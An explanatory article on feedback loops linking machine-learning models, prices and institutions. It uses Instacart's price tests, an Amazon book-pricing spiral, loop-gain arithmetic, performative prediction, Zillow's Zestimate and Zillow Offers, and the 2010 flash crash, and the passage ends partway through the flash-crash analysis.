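# Feedback loops between machine learning, prices and institutions, and whether they produce outcomes nobody chose

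## How a model, a price and an institution form a loop

Machine-learning systems set prices, trade shares, estimate what houses are worth and choose which posts people see. In response, shoppers switch brands, rival sellers change their own prices, and courts and legislatures change the rules. The systems then learn from records of these reactions. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output returns as part of its input. Many feedback loops are useful, but those that involve machine learning have drawn attention because they may lead to an unchosen outcome, meaning a collective result that no participant selected as a goal, even if somebody foresaw it or could have stopped it.

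Each loop has three parts. The model is software that estimates from past behaviour how people are likely to act, then chooses an action based on that estimate. The action changes a price, either because the model sets the price directly or because its buying and selling moves it. Buyers, sellers and investors use prices to decide where to put money or effort, so they act differently when the price changes. The institution is any organisation, such as a firm, court, regulator or legislature, that changes a rule, practice or strategy because of what has happened. Its response changes how people behave, which changes the data the model receives next.

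### One trip round the loop

Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company, bought the pricing firm Eversight in 2022, according to Fortune's *Instacart may be jacking up your grocery prices using AI* (2025). Eversight's tool let retailers run random price tests to see how shoppers reacted to higher or lower prices, as CTV News' *Instacart ends AI-driven price experiments after criticism* explained. The aim was to raise revenue, and Instacart claimed on its website that grocers who used the tool "see revenue growth of 1 to 3%", the law firm Mintz (2025) noted.

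In this invented example, a shop offers a carton of eggs to 100 people at $4.00 and to another 100 at $4.60. If 60 people buy at $4.00, the shop takes $240, and if 55 buy at $4.60, it takes $253. The shop therefore chooses the higher price and starts its next test from there. If only 50 people had bought at $4.60, the shop would have taken $230 and kept the lower price. A trained model or a manager with a spreadsheet can make this choice. Either way, the process is a feedback loop, because the price the shop sets now shapes the evidence it will later have about what shoppers will pay.

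Institutions entered the loop in late 2025. In September, Consumer Reports and the think tank Groundwork Collaborative had about 200 volunteers check the prices of 20 items in four cities. Fortune reported that volunteers who chose the same product from the same store at the same moment found different prices for about three quarters of the items, with some prices up to 23% higher than others. The price of the same basket varied by about 7% on average. The researchers extrapolated this to roughly $1,200 a year for a household of four, but Instacart disputed the extrapolation, according to Quartz.

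The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, then sent Instacart a formal demand for information about the tool. Instacart's share price fell by about 10% on the news, which brought a second price into the loop. A federal law against certain kinds of individualised pricing was also proposed. On 22 December Instacart ended all item price tests on its platform, according to its statement in CBS News' *Instacart to end AI price tests for retailers following investigation*. Retailers on the platform lost the test results they had been learning from.

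### Learned models and fixed rules

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) distinguishes knowledge-based AI from machine learning. In knowledge-based AI, people usually write the model in explicit symbols, and the same input generally gives the same answer. In machine learning, a training procedure derives the model from a large body of data. If training continues on new data, there is no guarantee that the model will still make the same predictions about the old data.

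Matias and Wright (2022), in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, use the term human-algorithm feedback for people and algorithms reacting to each other in ways that change the algorithm without further work by engineers. Their example is a list that Chicago's police used to decide whom to watch. Officers on patrol recorded the people they met, the software moved people with more police contact up the list, and officers who followed the list met them again.

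But a loop can keep driving prices up without any learning. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two Amazon sellers offering new copies of an out-of-print book on fly development for more than $1.7 million each. His account is in the AI Incident Database as *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook, evidently to be slightly cheaper. Some hours later bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own a copy and needed a margin to buy one if an order came in.

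Each rule makes commercial sense on its own, but together they multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, every day. At that rate, a copy that started at $135 would reach $23.7 million in 51 days. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, and the next day profnath cut its price to $106.23.

Anyone who knew both rules could have predicted the spiral by multiplying their factors. Learned models make the prediction harder, because nobody wrote the factors down and they can shift as the models adapt to one another. Search engines and the tools that push web pages up their rankings have been adapting to one another for decades. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) cites research in which the tools adapted rapidly to each change in a ranking algorithm.

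### Loop gain

Feedback can reinforce a movement or damp it. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading software built on language models, describes both kinds in share trading. When a price rises, traders who follow trends buy and push it higher, while traders who expect prices to return to normal sell and push it back down. Whether the market is stable depends on which group dominates.

Loop gain puts a number on this. It is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after one trip round the loop. Suppose something pushes a price up by an amount x and the gain is g. The first trip adds a further rise of gx, the next adds g²x, and so on:

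total = x + gx + g²x + g³x + … = x/(1 − g), for g between 0 and 1.

The shortcut on the right follows because everything after the initial push is a copy of the whole series, shrunk by the factor g. If the total is S, then S = x + gS, and solving for S gives x/(1 − g). For a push of 10:

| Loop gain | Successive movements | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 0, 0, 0 … | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 … | 20 |
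| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29 … | 100 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 … | grows without limit |
| 1.27 (roughly the book about flies) | 10, 12.7, 16.1, 20.5 … | grows without limit |

The same change in gain matters far more near 1 than near 0. A rise from 0.10 to 0.15 takes the total from 11.1 to 11.8, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles it from 100 to 200. A market can therefore look calm for years while its gain rises, then react violently to a push of ordinary size. At a gain of 1 or above, the formula no longer applies. Real prices do not rise forever, because something outside the arithmetic intervenes, as profnath eventually did.

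Real gains are not constant either. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) model a financial market in which the gain rises more than proportionally with the share of investors who use AI. They estimate a gain of 0.15 to 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18 to 54% larger. This range calls for caution because it depends partly on how strongly AI predictions affect the things they predict. Meng and Chen infer that strength from how long gaps between prices and underlying values persist, and they acknowledge that this does not establish causation. They also point out that any model of amplifying feedback yields the same 1/(1 − g) form, so finding that form in a market is not evidence that AI caused the amplification.

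In a damping loop the gain is negative, so each trip around the loop produces a movement in the opposite direction to the last. With a gain of −0.5, a push of 10 leads to movements of −5, then 2.5, then −1.25, and the total settles at about 6.7.

A correction that works with current data can fail when the data arrive late. Suppose a shop's price is $10 too high and its manager subtracts the latest known error every week. With current figures, she fixes the price in one step. With figures a week old, she does nothing at first, then cuts the price by $10, then cuts it by $10 again because the old figures still show an error. The error runs 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and never settles. If she corrected by half as much each time, the swings would die out. *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (2025) has a related result, that cooperation can rise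 and fall in cycles when a group's incentives respond to its past behaviour.

Institutions are usually the slowest part of the loop. Eversight could show two shoppers different prices at the same moment, but the tests did not end until more than three months after the volunteers began their month of checks at the start of September.

### Hayek and Soros on results that nobody planned

Economists were interested in unplanned results long before software set prices, and some admired them. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how an economy can use knowledge that no single mind possesses. Much of that knowledge is local and short-lived. One person knows of an idle machine, and another knows of a half-empty ship. The details that mattered would be gone by the time a central planner had gathered this knowledge into statistics.

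Hayek's answer was the price system, and he used tin as his example. If a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, its price rises. Users economise, some switch to substitutes, the substitutes become more expensive in turn, and suppliers move to fill the gaps. Hardly any of these people know what started the changes, and Hayek thought it significant that they don't need to. He called the result a "marvel" and stressed that nobody had designed the price system; people had "stumbled upon" it before they understood it. He did not think the adjustments were perfect, and he added that the system works less well as prices become more rigid.

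Hayek's tin market is a damping loop, in which scarcity raises the price and the higher price eases the scarcity. This works because the price reflects how scarce tin is. A randomly assigned price gap of 23% between two shoppers in the same store at the same moment reflects nothing about the supply of groceries. It helps the seller learn about the shoppers but gives them no useful information.

AI may also weaken Hayek's premise that knowledge must stay dispersed. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI can write down knowledge that only local people used to have, and can process far more of it in one place. They expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find early evidence largely consistent with this. They also discuss conditions that would still favour decentralisation.

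The investor George Soros started from the opposite suspicion, that prices are often wrong and that their errors have consequences. Soros (2014), in *Fallibility, reflexivity and the human uncertainty principle*, argues that people's thinking does two jobs at once. They try to understand the world, and they try to change it to their advantage. In a market each job interferes with the other, because what people believe about a price affects what they buy, and what they buy affects the price. He calls this reflexivity. "It is raining" is true or false whatever anybody thinks; a belief that house prices will rise can help to make them rise. (Computer scientists now call a forecast that changes its own outcome a performative prediction.)

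Soros's simplest case is a property boom. Credit becomes cheap, so people buy and property values rise. Fewer borrowers default, so lenders conclude that property loans are safe and relax their standards, which makes credit easier still. They wrongly assume that the value of the collateral does not depend on the supply of credit. When the process reverses, forced sales push values down, usually faster than they rose. Institutions are also part of his account, because regulators respond to crises with new rules, market participants adjust to those rules, and neither group fully understands the other.

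Soros thinks damping feedback is more common than reinforcing feedback but has smaller consequences, so his view is compatible with Hayek's tin example. The weakness of reflexivity is that it can explain almost any boom afterwards but cannot predict when one will end. Soros accepts that his theory is "pseudo-scientific" by the standards of the philosopher Karl Popper, and says much depends on whether anyone can model the loops properly.

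In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012), Filimonov and Sornette treated some price changes in a contract on the S&P 500 share index as caused by outside news and others as triggered by earlier changes. They measured the average number of further changes that each change directly triggers. According to *The limits of statistical significance of Hawkes processes fitted to financial data* (2014), this number has the same threshold as loop gain, and when it is below 1, each chain of triggered changes almost surely ends.

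Filimonov and Sornette found values between 0.7 and 0.8 after early 2007. By the formula above, one piece of outside news would lead to between 3.3 and 5 price changes in all. Other researchers objected that the method assumes old price changes lose their influence too quickly. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) reviews this dispute. The objection matters because the total rises steeply as the value approaches 1, and would be 20 at 0.95. The measure also counts every kind of internal reaction, so it cannot separate the effects of the mistaken beliefs Soros described from those of ordinary trading.

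### What to find out about a loop

Five facts make one loop comparable with another. The grocery tests and the book about flies already differ on most of them.

| | Grocery price tests | The book about flies |
|---|---|---|
| What the software observed and optimised | Shoppers' reactions to random prices, in pursuit of revenue | The rival's price; each rule kept a fixed ratio to it |
| Which price came back | The price after each test, and later Instacart's share price | The rival's new price, every day |
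| Who responded | Shoppers, researchers, the FTC, investors and Instacart | The other seller's software, and finally profnath |
| What resulted | Prices up to 23% apart, then an end to the tests | A peak of $23.7 million, then a price of $106.23 |
| Who knew and could have stopped it | Instacart knew and could stop it; it had said on its website that shoppers were unaware of the tests | Either seller could have set a ceiling, but for weeks neither seems to have noticed |

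The last row is the hardest to fill in, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much responsibility follows from it. The people who know what is happening may not be the ones who can stop it. Eisen worked out why the book's price was rising but couldn't stop it, and the two sellers, who could have at any time, weren't watching. Nobody chose the $23.7 million price, but Instacart ran its tests to produce price gaps, and it ended the tests within two weeks of the study's release.

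## House-price estimates that influence house prices

Zillow, an American property website, publishes an estimate of each home's value, called the Zestimate. Many sellers and buyers take it into account when they agree on a price, and Zillow bases its later estimates partly on those prices. An error in an estimate can therefore influence a sale price, which then counts as evidence that the estimate was right.

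### How the Zestimate gets into the price

Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, describe Zillow's algorithm as far as outsiders can reconstruct it. Zillow publishes price estimates, called Zestimates, for 104 million American homes. The algorithm estimates each home's price by averaging the prices of similar homes that are for sale or have recently sold. An estate agent would do much the same, but might look at several homes, while the algorithm may use hundreds. Zillow also draws on public records and details that users submit.

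During a sale, the estimate and the price affect each other in turn:

1. While the home is off the market, its Zestimate depends on the prices of comparable homes.
2. The owner decides to sell, checks the Zestimate and sets a list price.
3. Zillow revises the Zestimate, using the list price and any new details in the listing.
4. Buyers see the list price with the revised Zestimate just below it, and make offers.
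5. Zillow uses the list price and the sale price to estimate the value of comparable homes, whose owners may sell next.

Zillow has a good reason to use the list price, which may reflect improvements the algorithm has no record of, such as a new kitchen. In March 2022 Zillow put its median error at 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for homes off it. Zillow also keeps an unpublished version of the Zestimate that doesn't use the listing, according to an article quoted in Legally Sociable's *It might not matter how wrong Zillow’s price estimates are* (2024). In Austin, about 94% of listed homes sold within 10% of the last published Zestimate, compared with about 66% for the unpublished one.

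When a house sells for close to its estimated price, the estimate may have been accurate, or people may have followed it. The sales data look the same in both cases. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) presents a theory in which the algorithm underestimates its own error, sellers rely on it too heavily, and sale prices diverge from what buyers would otherwise have paid.

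### Performative prediction

Economists saw the problem long before Zillow existed. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change people's behaviour and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1. The outcome cannot be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1. As long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, some forecast in that range must equal the outcome it causes.

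Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, brought this idea into machine learning. Standard theory assumes that a model's data come from a source that the model cannot affect. The paper replaces this fixed source with a distribution map, D(θ), where θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once people act on that model's predictions. For Zillow, D(θ) would describe the homes and prices that follow from publishing a particular set of estimates.

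The loss, ℓ(Z; θ), measures how badly model θ does on an observation Z. A common choice is the square of the gap between the estimate and the price. Performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), where Z comes from D(θ).

Because θ appears twice, changing the model changes both the predictions and the outcomes used to score them. Developers usually deal with shifting data by repeatedly retraining, which means fitting a new model to the latest data and deploying it. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produced gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the data it would produce.

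### When retraining settles

Take an invented neighbourhood of identical homes that would each sell for $400,000 if nobody published estimates. Zillow's estimate starts too high, at $440,000, and each extra dollar of estimate adds 50 cents to the sale price. Homes sell for $420,000, so the retrained model estimates $420,000. The next homes sell for $410,000, and the error keeps halving. Other responses lead to very different results:

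| Change in price per extra $1 of estimate | Successive estimates, in thousands of dollars | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 440, 420, 410, 405 … | settles at 400 |
| $1.00 | 440, 440, 440, 440 … | every estimate confirms itself |
| $1.20 | 440, 448, 457.6, 469.1 … | grows without limit |
| −$0.50 | 440, 380, 410, 395 … | swings, then settles at 400 |

In the $1.00 row, checking the model against sales would not reveal the $40,000 error, because every sale matches its estimate. In the last row, the prediction is partly self-defeating, perhaps because a high estimate sends buyers elsewhere. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives an example from medicine, in which a hospital that expects a discharged patient to return may arrange extra care that keeps the patient well.

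Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The three symbols have these meanings:

- ε (sensitivity) limits how much the data change when the model changes. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) must never exceed ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average amount by which one would have to move the observations to turn one set into the other.
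- β (smoothness) limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. Training uses this slope to decide which way to adjust the model.
- γ (strong convexity) is the least curvature that the loss can have. If the loss is a valley with the best model at the bottom, a high γ means steep sides, so new data cannot move the bottom very far.

The condition follows from combining these limits. If the model moves by a distance d, the data move by at most εd. The slope of the loss then changes by at most βεd, which shifts the lowest point of a valley with curvature γ by at most βεd/γ. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is an upper limit on the loop gain. For the squared error in the housing example, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. With ε at 0.5, ten rounds of retraining reduce a $40,000 error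 to about $39.

If the condition fails, retraining may still settle, but it isn't guaranteed to. The estimates can grow, as in the $1.20 row, or alternate forever. Suppose buyers search in price bands. An estimate of $400,000 or more puts a home in a band with few buyers, and it sells for $380,000. A lower estimate puts it in a busy band, and it sells for $420,000. If the model learns only from the latest sales, an estimate of $420,000 leads to one of $380,000, which leads back to $420,000. No estimate equals the price it causes, because the price drops from above the estimate to below it when the estimate reaches $400,000.

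### A stable model can be a poor one

Stability means only that a model fits the data it produced. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and their example can be adapted to housing. Suppose that half of all homes have been renovated, and that a model predicts each home's chance of selling within a month. Without the model, 70% of renovated homes and 30% of the others would sell in that time. Buyers are quicker to buy homes with high predictions, so a home's actual chance of selling rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points its prediction is above 50%, and falls by 2 points for every 10 points its prediction is below 50%.

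Retraining settles on predictions of 75% and 25%, and those are the shares that sell. Yet a model that predicts 83% and 17% does better on performative risk, with an average squared error of 0.183 instead of 0.188, even though only 77% and 23% of the homes then sell. Its exaggeration makes each prediction less accurate, but it also makes the outcomes more lopsided and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. (How far a company can steer people in this way is its performative power.)

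Perdomo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far apart the stable and optimal models can be. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this limit is too loose to be useful in some problems. In its example, retraining converges whenever ε is below γ/β, but when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, it converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, deal with cases where retraining never settles. They study learning procedures that update a model as data arrive. Such a procedure has "no regret" if its average loss eventually comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight. They prove that, for a no-regret procedure, choosing at random among all the models it has produced gives an approximately stable mixture. The shortfall from perfect stability is at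 most the total regret divided by the number of rounds, which shrinks towards zero. The result holds however people respond to predictions, and it extends to data that depend on the whole history of past models, which is closer to a real housing market. Without randomisation, a stable model may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute.

In the price-band example, a model that learns from all past sales instead of the latest ones would estimate 380, 400, 393, 400, 396 and 400 thousand dollars, approaching 400. But homes would still sell for either $380,000 or $420,000, so nearly every estimate would be off by about $20,000. The guarantee applies to the learning procedure, so it can hold even while prices keep jumping and a better model exists.

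### What happened when Zillow changed its algorithm

It is hard to measure whether the real housing market resembles the 50-cent row or the $1.20 row. Homes with high Zestimates usually sell for high prices, but that may be because they are good homes. To isolate the effect of the estimates, Fu and colleagues needed them to change while the homes stayed the same.

Zillow updated its algorithm in April, June and October 2019, changing most Zestimates abruptly and without warning to individual sellers. Fu and colleagues collected data on about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. They used only the part of each change that came from the algorithm revaluing visible features such as floor area. This part served as an instrumental variable, which isolates the effect of the estimate as long as sellers and buyers did not revalue the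 same features in the same way at the same time.

A 1% higher Zestimate before listing raised the list price by 0.733%. Among homes listed within about a month of an update, where the method is most reliable, the figure was 0.579%. The effect on buyers was much smaller. With the list price held fixed, a 1% higher Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.081%.

The list-price result is based on 17,364 homes, but the sale-price result is based on only 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, because Texas does not require sellers to disclose sale prices. The sale-price result is also less robust, since without the June update the estimated effect falls to 0.054% and is no longer statistically significant. Yu (2020) provides some independent support, having studied 120,482 sales around Philadelphia and also found that sale prices respond to outside shocks to the Zestimate.

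The first version of *Human-Algorithm Interactions* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2022) found that list prices depend more on the Zestimate in cities that do not require disclosure of sales information and in neighbourhoods where homes differ more. The loop is therefore likely to be strongest where people have the least other information to correct the estimate.

Fu and colleagues simulated these effects over time for 10,000 comparable homes with a normal sale price of 100 and a normal list price of 102. In week 21 they raised all the Zestimates by an average of 20%. List prices jumped, sale prices rose less, and both were back to normal after about 60 weeks. A 20% shock to sale prices faded in about 20 weeks. The algorithm's averaging helped prices recover, because a mistake about one home makes little difference to the average of many. In another run, they hid any Zestimate that was more than 20 away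 from the list price, and list prices recovered sooner. Zillow appears to do something similar.

Fu and colleagues then looked for the same fading in real prices after the United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on 13 March 2020. Some homes were listed in the month before the declaration but found a buyer only after it. Their sellers had set list prices before the shock, so an unusually high or low sale price relative to the list price indicated how local buyers had reacted. After adjusting for the features of homes and areas and for each postcode's 2019 pattern, they compared homes listed later in postcodes that had received an upward shock with those in postcodes that had received a downward one.

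| Homes listed in 2020 | Gap in Zestimates before listing | Gap in list prices | Gap in sale prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April | 5.6% | 1.6% | −1.5% |
| May–June | 4.8%* | 4.3%* | 4.7%* |
| July–August | 4.5% | 4.9%* | 2.7% |
| September–October | 2.1% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| November–December | 4.0% | 2.3% | −2.7% |

*Approximate percentages; an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.*

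Fu and colleagues conclude that the disturbance faded within months. The sale prices fit this well, but the evidence from the Zestimates is less clear. Their gap was still 4.0% at the end of the year, with a margin of error from about −2% to 10%, so it may have closed completely or may have been as large as at the start. The results are still evidence against a runaway loop, which should have widened all three gaps.

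### How large the loop gain is

Fu and colleagues explain the fading by noting that each effect they measured is below 1. This doesn't guarantee that an error will fade, because it can travel by several routes whose effects add up. The gain of the whole loop matters more, and we can estimate it roughly from their coefficients.

Suppose that every Zestimate in an area is 10% too high. Sellers then list their homes 7.3% too high. In the simulation's equations, these list prices raise the Zestimates of the listed homes to about 14.1% too high, and buyers then pay about 1.1% too much. The next Zestimates average the new list prices and sale prices. With equal numbers of each, they are about 4.2% too high, so the loop gain is about 0.42.

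The gain of 0.42 is probably too low, because in the simulation a list price affects the sale price only through the Zestimate. In the data, homes listed 1% higher sold for 0.939% more. If that whole association were causal, buyers in the example would pay about 8.0% too much and the gain would be about 0.77. Some of the association must reflect real differences between homes, so a gain between 0.42 and 0.77 is more plausible than either end. A single error fades anywhere in this range, falling below a tenth of its original size after three trips round the loop at 0.42 and after nine at 0.77.

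A single error is also the easiest test of whether errors fade. *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values* (2024) criticises Fu and colleagues for assuming that errors in opposite directions eventually cancel out and that the pandemic was a shock from outside the loop. It argues that strategic behaviour could instead make errors build on each other in one direction. The criticism about cancelling is not quite fair, since the simulated shock raised Zestimates by 20% on average and still faded. But the evidence does not cover repeated errors in one direction. If sellers added 1% of optimism in every round and Zillow did not correct for it, prices would end up permanently 1.7% too high at a gain of 0.42, and 4.3% too high at 0.77. They would not keep rising as the price of the book about flies did.

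### Zillow Offers

A wrong Zestimate costs Zillow little directly, but in 2018 the company started Zillow Offers, a business in which a wrong price cost it a great deal. Zillow Offers bought homes from their owners, renovated them and resold them. Its revenue rose from $186 million in the third quarter of 2020 to $1.17 billion in the same quarter of 2021. In that later quarter it bought 9,680 homes but sold only 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported.

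On 17 October 2021, news broke that Zillow would make no new offers on homes for the rest of the year. The company blamed a backlog of renovations and "operational capacity constraints", according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). On 1 November it was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). The next day, Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff.

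Zillow Group (2021) announced that it had written down the value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for. That is about $31,000 for each home it bought that quarter, or roughly 8% of the $400,000 average price of the homes offered to investors. The percentage is only a guide, because the two groups of homes are not the same. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in the quarter. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mainly on homes it had already contracted to buy at prices it now knew were too high.

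Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said the company was ending its home-buying business because "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". According to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, the company found it too hard to predict prices more than about six months ahead, and the business needed too much capital.

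In October, Zillow had blamed a shortage of renovation capacity, which is compatible with this explanation. A home that waits for repairs sells later, so the forecast has to stay accurate for longer, and the company needs money to keep the home in the meantime. Zillow acknowledged in November that limits on renovation and resale had held back the division's revenue. These limits can explain why homes piled up, but not why Zillow had paid too much for them.

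Another possible explanation is that sellers knew more about their homes than Zillow's model did. Suppose the model values two homes at $400,000 each, when one is worth $380,000 and the other $420,000. Its estimates are right on average, but if Zillow offers $400,000 for both, only the owner of the worse home accepts, and Zillow overpays by $20,000. Fu and colleagues note that list prices carry sellers' private information, and the Zestimate's much larger errors on unlisted homes are consistent with that. A company that makes an offer before a home has a list price lacks this information. This does not show that buying a disproportionate share of overvalued homes caused the losses in 2021, and Zillow's announcement did not distinguish this effect from a general misjudgement of the market.

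Most of this failure can be explained by ordinary error in six-month price forecasts, which the renovation backlog made more expensive, without any feedback loop. Selection by sellers comes closer to feedback, because Zillow's offers determined which homes it got, so the data depended on the model in the sense Perdomo and colleagues describe. But this selection causes losses from the first purchase, even if the model is never retrained on the results.

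Zillow's purchases could have created real feedback by serving as comparable sales. If the company overpaid for homes, those sales would raise its estimates for similar homes nearby, leading it to bid more for them. The strength of this effect depends on Zillow's share of local sales. If it overpaid by 8% and its purchases made up 5% of the comparable homes, the average price of those homes would rise by only 0.4%, one-twentieth of the overpayment. Zillow Offers spread its purchases over dozens of markets, so the loop would have mattered much only if its share was far higher in particular neighbourhoods, and no published measurement shows that it was.

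Zillow closed its home-buying business within weeks of halting its offers, because it bore the losses when its prices were wrong. It kept the Zestimate, whose errors cost sellers and buyers more than they cost Zillow.

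## Trading algorithms and sudden market crashes

Trading programs can react to one another within thousandths of a second, whereas homeowners, buyers and Zillow's model take weeks. A loop between trading programs can therefore repeat many times before anyone notices it. In the "flash crash" on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and rebounded almost as fast.

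The programs that traded that day probably followed mostly fixed rules, like the rules used by the two sellers of the book about flies. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) point out in *The Flash Crash* that analysts have no access to the programs' specifications, so outsiders cannot be certain. But the program at the centre of the official account followed one simple rule, which makes the crash a useful starting point for thinking about programs that learn.

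### The crash of 6 May 2010

Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, investigated the crash. Their staff published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) that September. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary.

According to the summary, the crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth a little over $50,000. Investors use E-minis to bet on the whole share market or to protect themselves against a fall in it.

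Prices had been sliding all day because of the European debt crisis. Unfilled orders to buy E-minis fell from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. Eastern time. At 2:32, a mutual-fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, started selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect against losses on shares it already owned.

The company's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. The same company had earlier needed more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, when it combined manual trading with programs that did consider price and time.

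*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains that the volume rule created a feedback loop, in which the first sales increased trading volume and the program responded by selling faster. If each contract the program sells changes hands n times in the next minute, including the original sale, it adds n contracts to the volume. The program then sells 0.09n more contracts, so the loop gain is 0.09n. If the first buyer keeps the contract, n is 1 and the gain is 0.09. If the contract changes hands 12 times, the gain is 1.08, and the selling accelerates until the order is complete. Much of that afternoon's volume came from other sellers, so the actual gain may have been far below 1.

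The program's contracts changed hands many times. The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and try not to hold much at any moment. Once they had bought as much as they wanted, they began to sell too.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's program starts to sell. High-frequency traders build up about 3,300 contracts. |
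| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of their contracts. They trade nearly 140,000 in all, over a third of the volume. The price falls by about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but increase their holdings by only about 200. The price falls by another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | Orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, less than 1% of the morning's level. The exchange pauses trading for five seconds. |
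| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and then starts to rise. |
| 2:51 | The fund company's program stops selling. |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to where it was before the drop. |

By the time of the pause, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. It sold the other 40,000 or so more than twice as fast, in less than six minutes after the pause, while the price was rising. The size of the order therefore cannot explain the fall on its own. The program's selling hurt the price far more when few buyers were left than it did after they had returned.

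The fall spread to shares through arbitrageurs, traders who profit from small price gaps between markets. They bought E-minis, which had become cheap, and sold either the underlying shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. SPY fell by more than 6% in the four and a half minutes before the pause.

Many share-trading firms' programs stopped automatically after a large price move. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real. Some wondered whether the data were wrong, and others feared a catastrophe they had not heard about yet. Many firms offered worse prices or withdrew from the market. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder offers to buy for as little as a penny, which trading firms posted only because they were required to quote a price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were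 back at $39.51 by 2:50.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 level, and the exchanges later cancelled them. But over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

### The dispute over causes

On the day the summary came out, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". The trading volumes are consistent with this. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their positions sold more than 80,000 contracts, while investors adding to theirs bought about 50,000. Without the program's 35,000 contracts, the buyers could have absorbed all the selling if everyone else had behaved the same way. But more than half of the selling came from other investors, who were leaving a market that had been falling since the morning.

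High-frequency traders are another plausible cause of the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined their role using records of every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, with an identifier for each of more than 15,000 trading accounts. Among the accounts that traded often but held small positions, they classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. They tested how each group's holdings moved with the price, second by second.

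High-frequency traders' behaviour during the fall was statistically indistinguishable from their behaviour on the three days before, but market makers' behaviour changed. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the fund company's order of 75,000. They were willing to buy contracts and pass them on, but they could not hold anything close to the full order until long-term buyers arrived.

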